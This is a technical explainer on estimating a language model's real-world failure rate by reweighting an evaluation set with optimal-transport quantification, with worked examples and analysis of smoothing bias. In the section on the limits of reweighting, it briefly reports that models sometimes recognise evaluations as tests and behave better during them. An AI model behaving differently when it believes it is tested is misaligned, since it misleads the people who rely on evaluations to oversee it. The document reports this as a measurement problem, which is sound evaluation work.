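# Estimating a model's failure rate in deployment by reweighting an evaluation set with optimal transport

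## What is estimated and from which data

Before releasing a language model, developers usually test it on a fixed set of prompts and record how often its responses fail. A failure can be a fabricated citation, code that does not run, or instructions for something dangerous. Once the model is in public use, the number that matters is the deployment failure rate, the share of responses to real users that fail. This rate can be far from the failure rate on the test set, because the test set rarely contains different kinds of prompts in the same proportions as users send them.

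Optimal-transport quantification is one way to estimate a model's failure rate in deployment from its evaluation score. It uses a labeled evaluation set, whose mix of cases doesn't match deployment, and a sample of unlabeled deployment traffic. The estimator searches for the category weights that make the evaluation set most closely resemble the traffic, and uses those weights to estimate the share of traffic in each category. Researchers developed the method on cell measurements and satellite images. There seems to be no published test of it on chatbot traffic, so its accuracy there has to be inferred from other fields.

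### Why a test score is not a failure rate

Suppose an evaluation set holds 1,000 prompts of three kinds: coding requests, factual questions, and adversarial prompts, which people write to make a model misbehave. The developer runs the model on all of them and labels each response as a failure or not. Real users send the same three kinds of prompt in different proportions.

| Category | Items in evaluation set | Failure rate | Share of evaluation set | Share of deployment traffic |
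|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Factual | 300 | 4% | 30% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial | 500 | 30% | 50% | 0.5% |

The model fails on 20 coding items, 12 factual items and 150 adversarial items. That is 182 failures in 1,000, a raw score of 18.2%. Weighting the same three failure rates by the deployment shares gives

0.40 × 10% + 0.595 × 4% + 0.005 × 30% = 6.53%.

Both calculations use the same model and the same failure rate for each kind of prompt. Only the mix of prompts differs, and this makes the raw score almost three times the failure rate in deployment. An evaluation set with too many easy prompts would instead make the raw score too low. The mix also affects which prompts account for most of the failures. Adversarial prompts cause 82% of failures in the evaluation set but about 2% in deployment, where coding requests cause 61%. A rare failure may still deserve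 more attention than a common one if it does more harm.

Developers often skew the mix of cases in an evaluation set on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly, after earlier tests had become too easy to show progress. OpenAI warns that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such scores are useful for comparing successive models.

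A benchmark that wasn't designed to be hard has the same problem in a milder form. Its average gives every prompt equal weight, which is right only if the prompts are a random sample of the traffic of interest. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem et al., 2024) tried other weights on four benchmarks covering inference, common sense and summarisation. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models moved by up to 5 places in a ranking of 14. The models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so the changes may be larger or smaller for current models. The weights were either random or based on clusters of prompts on which the models performed alike, so the experiment measured how sensitive the rankings are to the weights but did not determine which weights are right.

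A developer can also set the weights by hand. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) assigns weights of 0.40 and 0.30 to two sets of mathematics problems, 0.20 to the ARC-Challenge questions and 0.10 to a test of truthfulness. It presents the weighted total as illustrative and checks how it changes with other weights. A developer with a log of real prompts can do better by estimating the weights from it.

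Reweighting corrects only the mix of prompts in the evaluation set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluations also mislead because they cover too few uses and because models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. Reweighting fixes neither problem. If a kind of prompt is missing from the evaluation set, there are no items of that kind to give more weight, and if a model behaves better during a test, its measured failure rate is wrong in every category.

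Sample size is a separate limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists representative inputs, a large enough sample, and robustness beyond the prompts tested as three requirements. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a failure barely help distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because that result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. A category with no observed failures adds zero to the weighted sum whatever its share, even if its true failure rate is not zero.

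### Outcomes or inputs as categories

The categories in the example were kinds of prompt, but they can also be kinds of outcome. Which data the developer needs depends on this choice.

In the outcome design, an item is a whole transcript, prompt and response together, and its category is the outcome, such as a fabricated citation, broken code or no failure. The true share of category k in the deployment traffic is π_k, and the failure rate is the sum of π_k over the failure categories. If 2% of transcripts contain a fabricated citation, 1% contain broken code and 97% have no failure, the failure rate is 3%. Each transcript must fall into exactly one category, so a response with two faults needs either a category for that combination or a rule about which fault counts.

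This design requires an evaluation set of transcripts with outcome labels, and traffic that includes the model's responses. It therefore suits monitoring a model already in use. Before release, the developer can get such responses only by having the new model answer prompts from an earlier deployment, as Williams and colleagues do.

In the input design, an item is a prompt and its category is a kind of request. Now π_k is the share of requests of kind k, and ρ_k is the fraction of those requests on which the model fails in deployment. The failure rate is

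π_1ρ_1 + π_2ρ_2 + … + π_Kρ_K,

where K is the number of categories. The traffic gives information about the shares only. Nobody has labelled the deployment responses, so ρ_k is unknown, and the developer puts in its place r_k, the failure rate of category k in the evaluation set. The figure of 6.53% depends on that substitution. If real coding requests were messier than the test items and failed 15% of the time, the same shares would give 8.53%.

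The input design needs no responses from the traffic, so it can be used before the new model is released. The developer estimates the shares from prompts that users sent to the current model, runs the new model on the evaluation set to get its r_k, and combines the two. This assumes that users will ask the new model for much the same things. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formalizes a closely related design in which the distribution of input profiles changes between evaluation and deployment, but the distribution of outcomes for a given profile stays the same. Every profile that occurs in deployment must also be possible in the evaluation.

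With the input design, one set of estimated shares works for any number of candidate models and failure types. However, the estimate does not change when only the model's behaviour changes. If a search tool breaks and the model starts to invent sources, the prompts look the same and the estimate stays at 6.53%. An estimate from whole transcripts can change in that case, provided the new failures resemble ones somebody has already labelled.

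Both designs require access to traffic. As OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, user conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them with outside researchers. An independent evaluator has to use a public substitute such as the WildChat dataset, whose mix of conversations may differ from that of the product under study.

### Estimating shares without labelling every item

The remaining step is to estimate the shares π_k. Quantification is the task of estimating category shares in a whole sample without having to label each item correctly. The "classify and count" method trains a classifier on the labelled items, runs it on the unlabelled ones and counts the predictions in each category. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) treats this method as the baseline that any genuine quantification method should beat, because the classifier's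 bias also biases the count.

The bias can be large even when the classifier is good. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives an example with 1,000 rooftops, of which 100 have solar panels. A classifier that recognises 98% of the rooftops with panels and wrongly reports panels on 3% of the other 900 counts 98 + 27 = 125, which is 25% too many.

The error is much worse for rare categories. If a classifier with the same two error rates is applied to 10,000 prompts, of which 50 are adversarial, as in the example above, it finds 49 of them and wrongly flags about 299 of the other 9,950. The estimated share is about 3.5% instead of 0.5%, and adversarial prompts contribute 1.04 percentage points to the estimated failure rate instead of 0.15. The same arithmetic applies to a judge, a language model that labels responses as failures or not, if the developer just counts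 its flags.

A quantification method can misclassify many items and still recover the share of each class, as long as the errors cancel or the method can correct for them. The transport estimator does not need to classify individual items, because it compares the two samples as wholes.

This problem long predates chatbots, and statisticians know it as estimating the weights in a mixture of distributions. *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (King and Lu, 2008) estimates the share of deaths due to each cause in regions without medical death certification. The data from a medical facility include caregivers' reports of symptoms and the cause of each death, while the data from the wider population include only the symptoms. Classifying the sentiment of tweets is a similar case, since most applications have no use for the class of an individual tweet, as *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021)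 points out. González and colleagues credit Forman with coining the name "quantification" for this problem in 2005.

### What may change between the evaluation set and the traffic

If the deployment traffic had the same make-up as the evaluation set, the evaluation set's own shares would be the answer. When the two differ, estimation requires an assumption about what stayed the same. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) explains that unlabelled data from the target (here the deployment traffic) contain no information about how labels depend on inputs there, so the data alone cannot determine how the target relates to the labelled source (here the evaluation set). The literature distinguishes three kinds of change.

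Under *label shift*, the category shares change while every category distribution stays the same. A category distribution is how the items in one category are spread over the space in which they are compared. For example, homework requests might grow from a tenth of a chatbot's traffic to a third when the school year starts, but still read as they did in summer. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes.

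Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, states the assumption as a pair of mixtures. Let Q_k be the distribution of category k, and α_k its share of the evaluation set. Then

evaluation set: α_1Q_1 + α_2Q_2 + … + α_KQ_K

deployment traffic: π_1Q_1 + π_2Q_2 + … + π_KQ_K.

The same Q_k appear in both lines. The labelled items give an estimate of each Q_k, so the only unknowns left are the K shares π_k, which add up to one. To estimate them, one can replace the π_k with candidate weights h_k and find the weights that bring the mixture closest to the traffic.

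Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, a large law firm might adopt the chatbot, making requests for case law more common without changing the chance that the model invents a citation on any given request.

Under *concept shift*, the probability of an outcome for the same input changes. For example, a prompt that used to produce a correct citation produces an invented one after the developer updates the model. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed to handle concept shift, and they expected any remedy to need another round of learning, possibly with new labels.

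Which assumption is plausible depends partly on the direction of causation. González and colleagues associate the factorisation behind label shift with problems where the category produces the features, and the one behind covariate shift with problems where the features produce the category. A user who wants code writes a coding prompt, so the category comes before the text, and label shift is a natural assumption for the shares in the input design. The outcome design applies label shift to outcomes, which is harder to justify because the prompt comes first and whether the response fails depends on it.

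In the table, coding, factual and adversarial items make up 22.0%, 35.2% and 42.8% of the non-failing responses in the evaluation set, and 38.5%, 61.1% and 0.4% of those in deployment. Label shift does not hold, because the non-failing responses are distributed differently in the two samples even though the model and the prompts of each kind are the same.

González and colleagues describe the same pattern in plankton surveys, where a broad class often grows because a single species inside it does. They observe that counting the species separately would reduce the problem to label shift. The corresponding step here is to split failed and sound responses by kind of input (coding, factual or adversarial), which gives six categories. The drawback is that six shares, instead of two, must be estimated from the same data. The three failure shares would be 4%, 2.38% and 0.15%, which add up to the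 6.53% that the input design gives.

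## How optimal transport recovers category shares

To find the mixture of categories closest to the traffic, the developer needs a measure of how far apart two samples are. Many standard measures fail on text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, compares how often the same points occur in two samples, but two collections of transcripts rarely share a transcript. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses the transport cost for this reason. It depends on the distances between points, so it is still useful when the samples have no points in common.

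### The transport plan and its cost

There are n evaluation items and m deployment items. Evaluation item i has weight a_i, and these weights sum to one. Each deployment item has weight 1/m. Optimal transport moves the weight on the evaluation items, like piles of sand, until it matches the weight on the deployment items.

A transport plan is a table with a row for each evaluation item and a column for each deployment item. The entry P_ij is the mass that moves from evaluation item i to deployment item j. A valid plan meets three constraints:

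P_ij ≥ 0 for every pair i, j

P_i1 + P_i2 + … + P_im = a_i for every evaluation item i

P_1j + P_2j + … + P_nj = 1/m for every deployment item j.

The second line means that all of an evaluation item's mass must be assigned to deployment items, and the third means that each deployment item must receive exactly its share.

Moving one unit of mass from i to j costs C_ij, usually the squared distance between the two items. For texts this can be the squared distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. The transport cost is the lowest total that any valid plan can achieve:

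W = minimum over P of the sum of P_ij × C_ij over all pairs i, j.

In Gaspard Monge's original 1781 problem, each source point goes to a single destination, which cannot work when one heavy item has to supply several light ones. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) explains how Kantorovich removed this restriction by letting an item's mass split. A valid plan then always exists, because every evaluation item can spread its mass evenly over all the deployment items. With n evaluation items and m deployment items, there is always an optimal plan with at most n + m − 1 positive entries. For 1,000 evaluation items and 10,000 deployment items, that is at most 10,999 of the ten million entries.

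A toy example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the embedding reduces every text to one of two signs, 0 or 1. Failures show 0 with probability 0.8 and non-failures with probability 0.3. The evaluation set has equal numbers of both, so 55% of its texts show 0. In the traffic, 35% do. Moving a unit of mass from one sign to the other costs 1, and leaving it in place costs nothing. If s is the mass that stays at sign 0, the constraints determine the rest of the plan:

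| | To traffic texts showing 0 | To traffic texts showing 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From evaluation texts showing 0 | s | 0.55 − s | 0.55 |
| From evaluation texts showing 1 | 0.35 − s | 0.10 + s | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

The cost is (0.55 − s) + (0.35 − s) = 0.90 − 2s. No entry may be negative, so s can be at most 0.35, which gives the lowest cost, 0.20. That plan moves the surplus of 0.20 from sign 0 to sign 1 and leaves everything else in place.

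### Choosing the category weights

The cost of 0.20 arises because the evaluation set contains too many failures. The estimator changes the mix and leaves the items where they are. Let Q̂_k be the empirical distribution of category k, which puts the same mass 1/n_k on each of the n_k evaluation items in that category. For trial weights h_k, the reweighted source is

h_1Q̂_1 + h_2Q̂_2 + … + h_KQ̂_K.

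An item in category k therefore has the weight a_i = h_k/n_k. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, every item has a weight of 0.001 in the raw score. With the deployment shares, each of the 200 coding items has a weight of 0.002 and each of the 500 adversarial items has a weight of 0.00001.

Write W(h) for the transport cost from the reweighted source to the traffic. The estimated shares are

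π̂ = the h that minimises W(h), subject to h_k ≥ 0 for every k and h_1 + h_2 + … + h_K = 1.

Mathematicians call the set of weights that meet these two conditions the simplex.

Two published methods share this objective. Redko, Flamary and colleagues introduced JCPOT in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift* (2019) and tested it on satellite images of Zurich, where the categories were roads, buildings, trees and grass. JCPOT can use several labelled images at once. It looks for the single set of category weights that minimises the sum of the transport costs from each labelled image to the unlabelled one, with a coefficient for each labelled image's importance.

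*CytOpT* (Freulon, Bigot and Hejblum, 2020) applied the idea to flow cytometry, which measures markers on cells as they pass one by one through a laser beam. Doctors need the proportions of cell types in a blood sample, for instance to monitor the immune system of a patient with HIV. Earlier automated methods classified every cell and then counted, whereas CytOpT uses one labelled sample and estimates the proportions directly. Both JCPOT and CytOpT add an entropic penalty that makes optimal transport faster to compute but can bias the estimated proportions.

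### Finding the lowest cost

The objective W(h) is convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum. For any two sets of weights h and h′, the average of their optimal plans is a valid plan for the average of h and h′, because the constraints are linear. The transport cost of this plan is the average of W(h) and W(h′), so the optimal plan for the averaged weights has at most that cost. The same argument works for any other weighted average of h and h′. *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (Cuturi and Doucet, 2013) proves convexity in the weights of single items. This extends to category weights because a_i = h_k/n_k is linear in h_k.

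In the two-sign example, let h be the trial weight of the failures. The reweighted source shows 0 with probability 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.5h, and the traffic does so with probability 0.35. The cost is the difference between the two:

W(h) = |0.3 + 0.5h − 0.35| = 0.5 × |h − 0.1|.

The curve is V-shaped. It equals 0.20 at h = 0.5, the mix of the evaluation set, and reaches zero at h = 0.1.

With many categories one cannot simply plot the curve, but a second calculation, the dual problem, shows which weights to change. It looks for a number u_i for each evaluation item and a number v_j for each deployment item that make

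a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + … + a_nu_n + (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_m)/m

as large as possible, while u_i + v_j stays at or below C_ij for every pair. The numbers can be read as the prices of a haulage firm that charges u_i to collect a unit of mass at i and v_j to deliver it at j, and may never charge more than the direct cost of the trip. The largest total the firm can charge equals the transport cost.

Cuturi and Doucet show that the optimal u_i give the slope of the cost with respect to the item weights. Adding a constant to every u_i and subtracting it from every v_j changes nothing, so only the differences between the u_i matter. Raising h_k adds weight evenly across the items of category k, so the slope for a category is the average of u_i over its items. To lower the cost, weight has to move from categories with a high average to categories with a low one.

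At h = 0.5 in the example, the reweighted source has too much mass at sign 0. The optimal u_i are 1 for texts showing 0 and 0 for texts showing 1. Their average is 0.8 for failures and 0.3 for non-failures, so moving one percentage point of weight from failures to non-failures lowers the cost by 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.005. When h is below 0.1, the source has too little mass at sign 0, so the two values of u_i swap and moving weight to failures lowers the cost. At the bottom of the V, the slope is not unique because several sets of u_i are optimal, one of which gives both categories the same average.

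Under label shift, the transport cost is always zero at the true shares, as it is in the example. Label shift assumes that the traffic is the mixture with weights π_k. If h_k equals π_k for every category, the reweighted source and the traffic are the same distribution, so no mass has to move. The cost is never negative, so no other weights can give a lower one. Redko and colleagues justify JCPOT this way. *On the potential benefits of entropic regularization for smoothing Wasserstein estimators* (Bigot, Freulon and colleagues, 2022) proves that the true shares are the only minimiser, provided that no two sets of weights produce the same mixture.

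That result is about whole distributions. In finite samples, the transport cost at the true shares is normally above zero, because every deployment text must get its mass from an evaluation text some distance away. Chance differences between the samples also move the minimum away from the true shares. Freulon and colleagues plotted the cost for blood samples from two patients, with the cells divided into two types. The cost fell as the trial weights approached the proportions experts had found by sorting the cells by hand.

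### Labelling each text or matching the samples

The classify-and-count method does much worse in the two-sign example. Sign 0 is more common among failures than among non-failures, so the classifier labels every text showing 0 as a failure and every text showing 1 as a non-failure. The method therefore estimates a failure rate of 35%. Only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points of that are true failures, and the other 27 points are non-failures that show 0. Another 2% of texts are failures that show 1, which the classifier mislabels as non-failures.

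Matching the distributions means solving 0.3 + 0.5h = 0.35, which gives

h = (0.35 − 0.3)/0.5 = 10%.

More careful labelling would not help. Among traffic texts that show 0, only 0.08/0.35 = 23% are failures. Someone who knew this and gave each text its more likely label would call all of them non-failures and report a failure rate of 0%. The sign contains too little information to classify individual texts, but its frequency in the whole sample is enough to determine the share of failures.

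The overlap between the categories makes the estimate less precise. If 36% of the sampled texts showed 0 instead of 35%, the estimate would rise from 10% to 12%. Bigot and colleagues describe the same kind of V-shaped cost for two categories at separate points. Their cost, |1/2 − h|, is twice as steep, and an error of one percentage point in the observed frequency moves the estimate by one percentage point. The constraints on h also affect small shares. If only 28% of texts showed 0, the formula would give −4%, but the constraints would make the estimator return 0%.

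This relies on the label shift assumption. If non-failures in the traffic showed 0 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3, a failure rate of zero would produce the same 35%.

### Giving each item its own weight

The estimator gives all items in a category the same weight. If the developer instead lets every a_i vary freely, the problem has a much simpler solution. Each deployment item needs a mass of 1/m, and the optimal plan takes all of it from the nearest evaluation item. Fixed weights might not give that evaluation item enough mass for all the deployment items around it, but free weights can. The optimal weight of an evaluation item is therefore the fraction of deployment items that have it as their nearest neighbour. The estimated failure rate is the fraction of deployment items whose nearest evaluation item is a failure.

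Reygner and Touboul gave a short proof of this equivalence in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion* (2020), and Cuturi and Doucet had mentioned the solution as a special case in 2013. Lang and colleagues proved the equivalence again in January 2026. They also showed that the solution is unique when the evaluation items come from a continuous distribution, because ties for the nearest item then have probability zero.

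Lang and colleagues also analyse the estimate's precision. Under their conditions, its variance in large samples is the same as if someone had labelled all m deployment items and averaged the results. Text is unlikely to meet these conditions. One of them requires the mean squared distance from a deployment item to its nearest evaluation item to shrink faster than 1/n. For evenly spread data in d dimensions, this squared distance shrinks at the rate n^(−2/d), which is fast enough only when d = 1. Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, analysed the more general method of copying outcomes from the k nearest neighbours and found that k = 1 is an optimal choice. According to Lang and colleagues, the method's error in that analysis is of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d). With 1,000 evaluation items and ten dimensions, the second term is about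 0.5. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, although the texts may occupy only a small part of that space.

Nearest-neighbour matching also relies on a different assumption. It copies an evaluation item's outcome to nearby traffic, which is right if the chance of failure at a given point is the same in both samples. This assumption is called covariate shift, and Lang and colleagues make it from the start.

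In the two-sign example, covariate shift does not hold. Among evaluation texts that show 0, 0.40/0.55 = 73% are failures, compared with 23% in the traffic. Among those that show 1, 0.10/0.45 = 22% are failures. If each traffic text takes its outcome from a random evaluation text with the same sign, the estimated failure rate is

0.35 × 73% + 0.65 × 22% = 40%,

four times the true rate. The transport cost gives no sign of the error. Texts with the same sign are at distance zero, so every such matching costs nothing, including one that uses only failures and gives a rate of 100%.

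If covariate shift held, and 73% of the traffic texts showing 0 were failures, the correct estimate would be 40%, not 10%. The evaluation set and the unlabelled traffic would each be the same whether or not covariate shift held, so we can't use them to decide which estimate to trust.

The covariate shift assumption is more plausible for whole transcripts than for the embeddings that the estimator compares. A transcript largely determines whether it contains, say, a fabricated citation, but an embedding leaves out detail, so transcripts with real and invented citations can have almost the same embedding. The chance of failure given that embedding then depends on how common invented citations are in the sample, which is the quantity to be estimated.

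### What tying the weights changes

Tied weights cannot reflect changes within a category. If Python questions become more common among coding requests, free weights increase on the Python items alone, but tied weights can only increase on all coding items together, and the remaining mismatch can distort the shares of other categories. Tied weights are a special case of free ones, so their lowest transport cost is never below that of nearest-neighbour matching. They also take more computation, because the developer has to solve an optimisation problem instead of looking up the nearest evaluation item for each deployment item.

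When the weights are tied, the labels help determine them by fixing which items' weights must rise and fall together. Free weights would stay the same if someone shuffled all the labels, because the developer uses the labels only afterwards, to add up the weights of the failures. In the two-sign example, tying the weights leaves 10% as the only solution with zero transport cost.

Tying the weights also reduces the number of unknowns. The evaluation set with 1,000 prompts in three categories has 999 free item weights but only two free category weights, since the three must add up to one. Tying also limits the influence of a single item. Suppose one mislabelled transcript is the nearest neighbour of 5% of the traffic. With free weights, the error moves the estimated failure rate by five percentage points. With tied weights, an item in a category of 200 never has more than 0.5% of the total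 weight, though a wrong label also slightly changes the distribution of the category the item ends up in.

The categories can be made finer, and if every evaluation item had its own category, the two estimators would be identical. The earlier split into six categories, by outcome and kind of request, is a small step in that direction.

### Soft labels for single items

The plan that gives the lowest cost can also provide labels for single deployment items. Column j of the plan lists how much mass item j receives from each evaluation item. Adding up the entries from one category, and multiplying by m because each deployment item has a total mass of 1/m, gives

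γ_jk = m × (sum of P_ij over the evaluation items i in category k).

This is a soft label, which gives the item a number between zero and one for each category, and these numbers add up to one. Freulon and colleagues interpret γ_jk as the probability that item j belongs to category k. Redko and colleagues use the same calculation to classify parts of a satellite image. The average of the soft labels for category k over all deployment items equals the estimated share π̂_k, because the row constraints fix the total mass that leaves each category.

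At h = 0.1 in the two-sign example, the reweighted source has a mass of 0.08 from failures and 0.27 from non-failures at sign 0. If both masses spread evenly over the traffic texts showing 0, each text has a soft label of 0.08/0.35 = 23% for failure. Each text showing 1 has a soft label of 0.02/0.65 = 3%. The soft labels average 10% over all the traffic. Rounding each text to its likelier category would return the estimate to 0%, so a developer who wants a total should add up the unrounded soft labels.

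Soft labels are useful only after the source has the right weights. Freulon and colleagues compared samples from two patients. One cell type made up 45.1% of the labelled sample and 73.9% of the other. Without reweighting, the row and column constraints force at least 28.8% of the total mass to move from the other cell type to this one, carrying the wrong label. With the estimated weights, the labels from the plan were very similar to the ones experts assigned by hand. Redko and colleagues illustrate the same problem with simulated data.

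Even when the shares are right, the label of a single item can be wrong. In the two-sign example, a plan with zero transport cost may match the failures that show 0 to any of the traffic texts that show 0, so only the group's average of 23% is meaningful. The entropic penalty removes this arbitrary choice by spreading the mass evenly among texts at the same point. Soft labels for a whole sample also require computing the full plan, which the shares alone do not.

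Soft labels could help a developer decide which transcripts people should read first. In the example, people would have to read about 100 randomly chosen texts to find ten failures, but only about 44 texts that show 0.

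## Computing the estimate and the bias that smoothing adds

The search for the best weights computes the transport cost for every set of weights it tries, and the exact computation is slow. Freulon and colleagues put its running time at order N³ log N for two samples of N items each, so doubling both samples makes it take more than eight times as long. The entropic penalty in CytOpT and JCPOT reduces the running time to about N² log N, but the estimated shares then depend on the strength of the penalty.

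### The entropic penalty and the Sinkhorn updates

An exact plan has few positive entries. *Entropic regularisation* adds a penalty of strength ε to the transport cost, which makes it cheaper to spread the mass over many pairs. In one common form, the penalised cost is the minimum over valid plans of

sum of P_ij × C_ij + ε × sum of P_ij × log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)),

where b_j = 1/m is the weight of deployment item j. The second sum is zero if every evaluation item spreads its mass evenly over the traffic, and positive for any other plan. As ε shrinks to zero, the penalised cost approaches the exact one.

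The best plan now has the form

P_ij = a_i b_j × exp((u_i + v_j − C_ij)/ε),

where u_i and v_j are smoothed versions of the haulage firm's prices. Only these n + m numbers are unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by starting with every v_j at zero and repeating two updates:

u_i = −ε × log(sum over j of b_j × exp((v_j − C_ij)/ε))

v_j = −ε × log(sum over i of a_i × exp((u_i − C_ij)/ε)).

The first update makes each row i of the plan sum to a_i. The second makes each column sum to 1/m, which moves the row sums slightly away from a_i, so the algorithm alternates between the two. Each pass uses the whole cost table and takes O(N²) time. A smaller ε requires more passes.

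In the two-sign example with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the exact plan moves a mass of 0.20 from sign 0 to sign 1. With ε = 0.5, the smoothed plan moves 0.213 that way and 0.013 back. An exact plan would never include both movements, because they partly cancel.

### Searching for the shares

Bigot and colleagues run the Sinkhorn updates at each trial h and use the resulting u_i as the slope of the cost. CytOpT avoids going through the whole table. In one simulation, Freulon and colleagues compared 115,783 source items with 68,981 target items, so the table would have about eight billion entries.

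CytOpT's first procedure, descent-ascent, has two loops. The inner loop estimates the prices u_i for the current weights. It draws one deployment item at random and calculates how that item would divide its demand among the evaluation items at current prices. It then raises the price u_i of each evaluation item whose weight a_i exceeds its part of that demand, and lowers the others. After ten draws, the outer loop uses the prices to change the category weights. To keep the weights positive and their sum at one, it writes them as a softmax,

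h_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

and adjusts the unrestricted numbers z_k. Freulon and colleagues ran the outer loop 10,000 times with ε = 0.0005.

With the softmax, the slope of the cost with respect to z_k is h_k × (ū_k − the weighted average of all the ū's), where ū_k is the average of u_i over category k. The factor h_k makes the steps small when the share is small. CytOpT starts from equal shares, so a run that stops too early can leave a rare category with too much weight. The softmax also lets a share get very close to zero but never reach it.

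The second procedure has a single loop. It adds another penalty, λ × (h_1 log h_1 + … + h_K log h_K), which allows the order of minimising over h and maximising over u to be swapped. For any u, the best share h_k is proportional to exp(−ū_k/λ), so the algorithm only has to update u, one random deployment item at a time. Its estimates levelled off about five times faster than with descent-ascent but were slightly less accurate on the cell data, so Freulon and colleagues used descent-ascent for their reported results. The extra penalty pulls the shares towards 1/K each. With λ = 0.0001 the pull is weak, but it is strongest for categories whose share is close to zero.

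For JCPOT, Redko and colleagues start with one table per labelled evaluation set, whose entries are exp(−C_ij/ε), and repeat three steps:

1. Scale the columns of every table so that each deployment item receives 1/m.
2. Add up the mass leaving each category in each table, and combine the totals across tables with a weighted geometric mean. The results are the new shares h_k.
3. Scale the rows so that each item in category k sends out h_k/n_k, with n_k counted separately for each set.

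The loop ends when the shares stop changing. On the first pass, step 1 is a softened form of nearest-neighbour matching, because each deployment item takes most of its mass from the evaluation items closest to it. Step 3 then ties the weights within each category. The geometric mean is sensitive to small values, so if two equally important sets give a category shares of 4% and 1%, these combine to 2%. A category missing from one set would get a share of zero even if all the others contained it, so each set needs examples of every category.

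### How smoothing biases the shares

Under label shift, the transport cost is zero at the true shares when ε = 0. When ε is above zero, the penalised cost is usually lowest at other shares, even with unlimited data. The direction of the error depends on which of two penalties the developer uses.

Bigot and colleagues use the penalty above, which measures the plan relative to the product of its row and column totals. CytOpT and JCPOT use the plan's plain entropy, the sum of P_ij × (log P_ij − 1). Splitting log P_ij into log(P_ij/(a_i b_j)) + log a_i + log b_j and using the row and column constraints gives

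plain penalty = relative penalty + sum of a_i log a_i + a constant.

For fixed weights the extra sum is also constant, so both penalties lead to the same plan. But the estimator varies the weights. Since a_i = h_k/n_k, the extra sum equals

h_1 log(h_1/n_1) + … + h_K log(h_K/n_K),

and this changes with h.

When ε is very large, the plain penalty outweighs the transport cost. The penalty's relative part is zero for the evenly spread plan at any h, so only the extra sum remains to be minimized. That sum is smallest when h_k = n_k/n, so the estimator returns the evaluation set's own shares regardless of the traffic.

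With the relative penalty, a very large ε also forces the evenly spread plan, but there is no extra sum. What remains is the transport cost of that plan,

h_1D_1 + … + h_KD_K,

where D_k is the average cost of moving an item of category k to a deployment item. This expression is linear in the shares, so the minimum puts all the weight on the category with the smallest D_k. In the two-sign example, D is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59 for failures and 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.44 for non-failures. The estimated failure rate is 0%.

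The table gives the minimum of each penalised cost in the two-sign example, with unlimited data and an evaluation set that is half failures. The last two columns show the same calculation for traffic with a 1% failure rate.

| ε | True rate 10%, relative penalty | True rate 10%, plain penalty | True rate 1%, relative penalty | True rate 1%, plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
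| 0.2 | 9.6% | 19.3% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 28.8% | 0% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 38.7% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Very large | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Smoothing distorts the estimates of rare failures first. At ε = 0.2, the relative penalty hardly affects the estimate of a 10% failure rate but halves the estimate of a 1% rate, and the plain penalty makes the estimate of the 1% rate almost sixteen times too high.

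In the example with three kinds of prompt, adversarial prompts would return to 50% of the weight in the plain penalty's limit, and the estimated failure rate would be the raw score of 18.2%. In the relative penalty's limit, they would get either 0% or 100% of the weight, and the estimate would be the failure rate of a single category. With squared distances, D_k is the squared distance between the average positions of the category and the traffic, plus the spread of each. A tightly clustered category near the middle of the traffic can therefore get all the weight even if it is rare.

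A moderate pull towards the evaluation set's shares does less harm when labelling single items than when estimating a failure rate. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) finds that shares only 30% of the way from the source's to the target's give half the improvement that the true shares would. A failure rate is linear in the shares, so the same shift moves the estimate only 30% of the way from 18.2% to 6.53%, which gives 14.7%.

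The relative penalty's bias has a statistical explanation. *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution* (Rigollet and Weed, 2018) shows that minimising this kind of penalised cost amounts to a maximum-likelihood fit that assumes the data contain Gaussian noise. *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport* (Vayer and Lasalle, 2025) gives a short proof for mixtures. With squared distances, the noise has variance ε/2 in each dimension, so a larger ε attributes more of the differences between texts to noise. The equivalence holds when the weights can vary freely, but with tied weights the penalised cost is in general only an upper bound on the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises.

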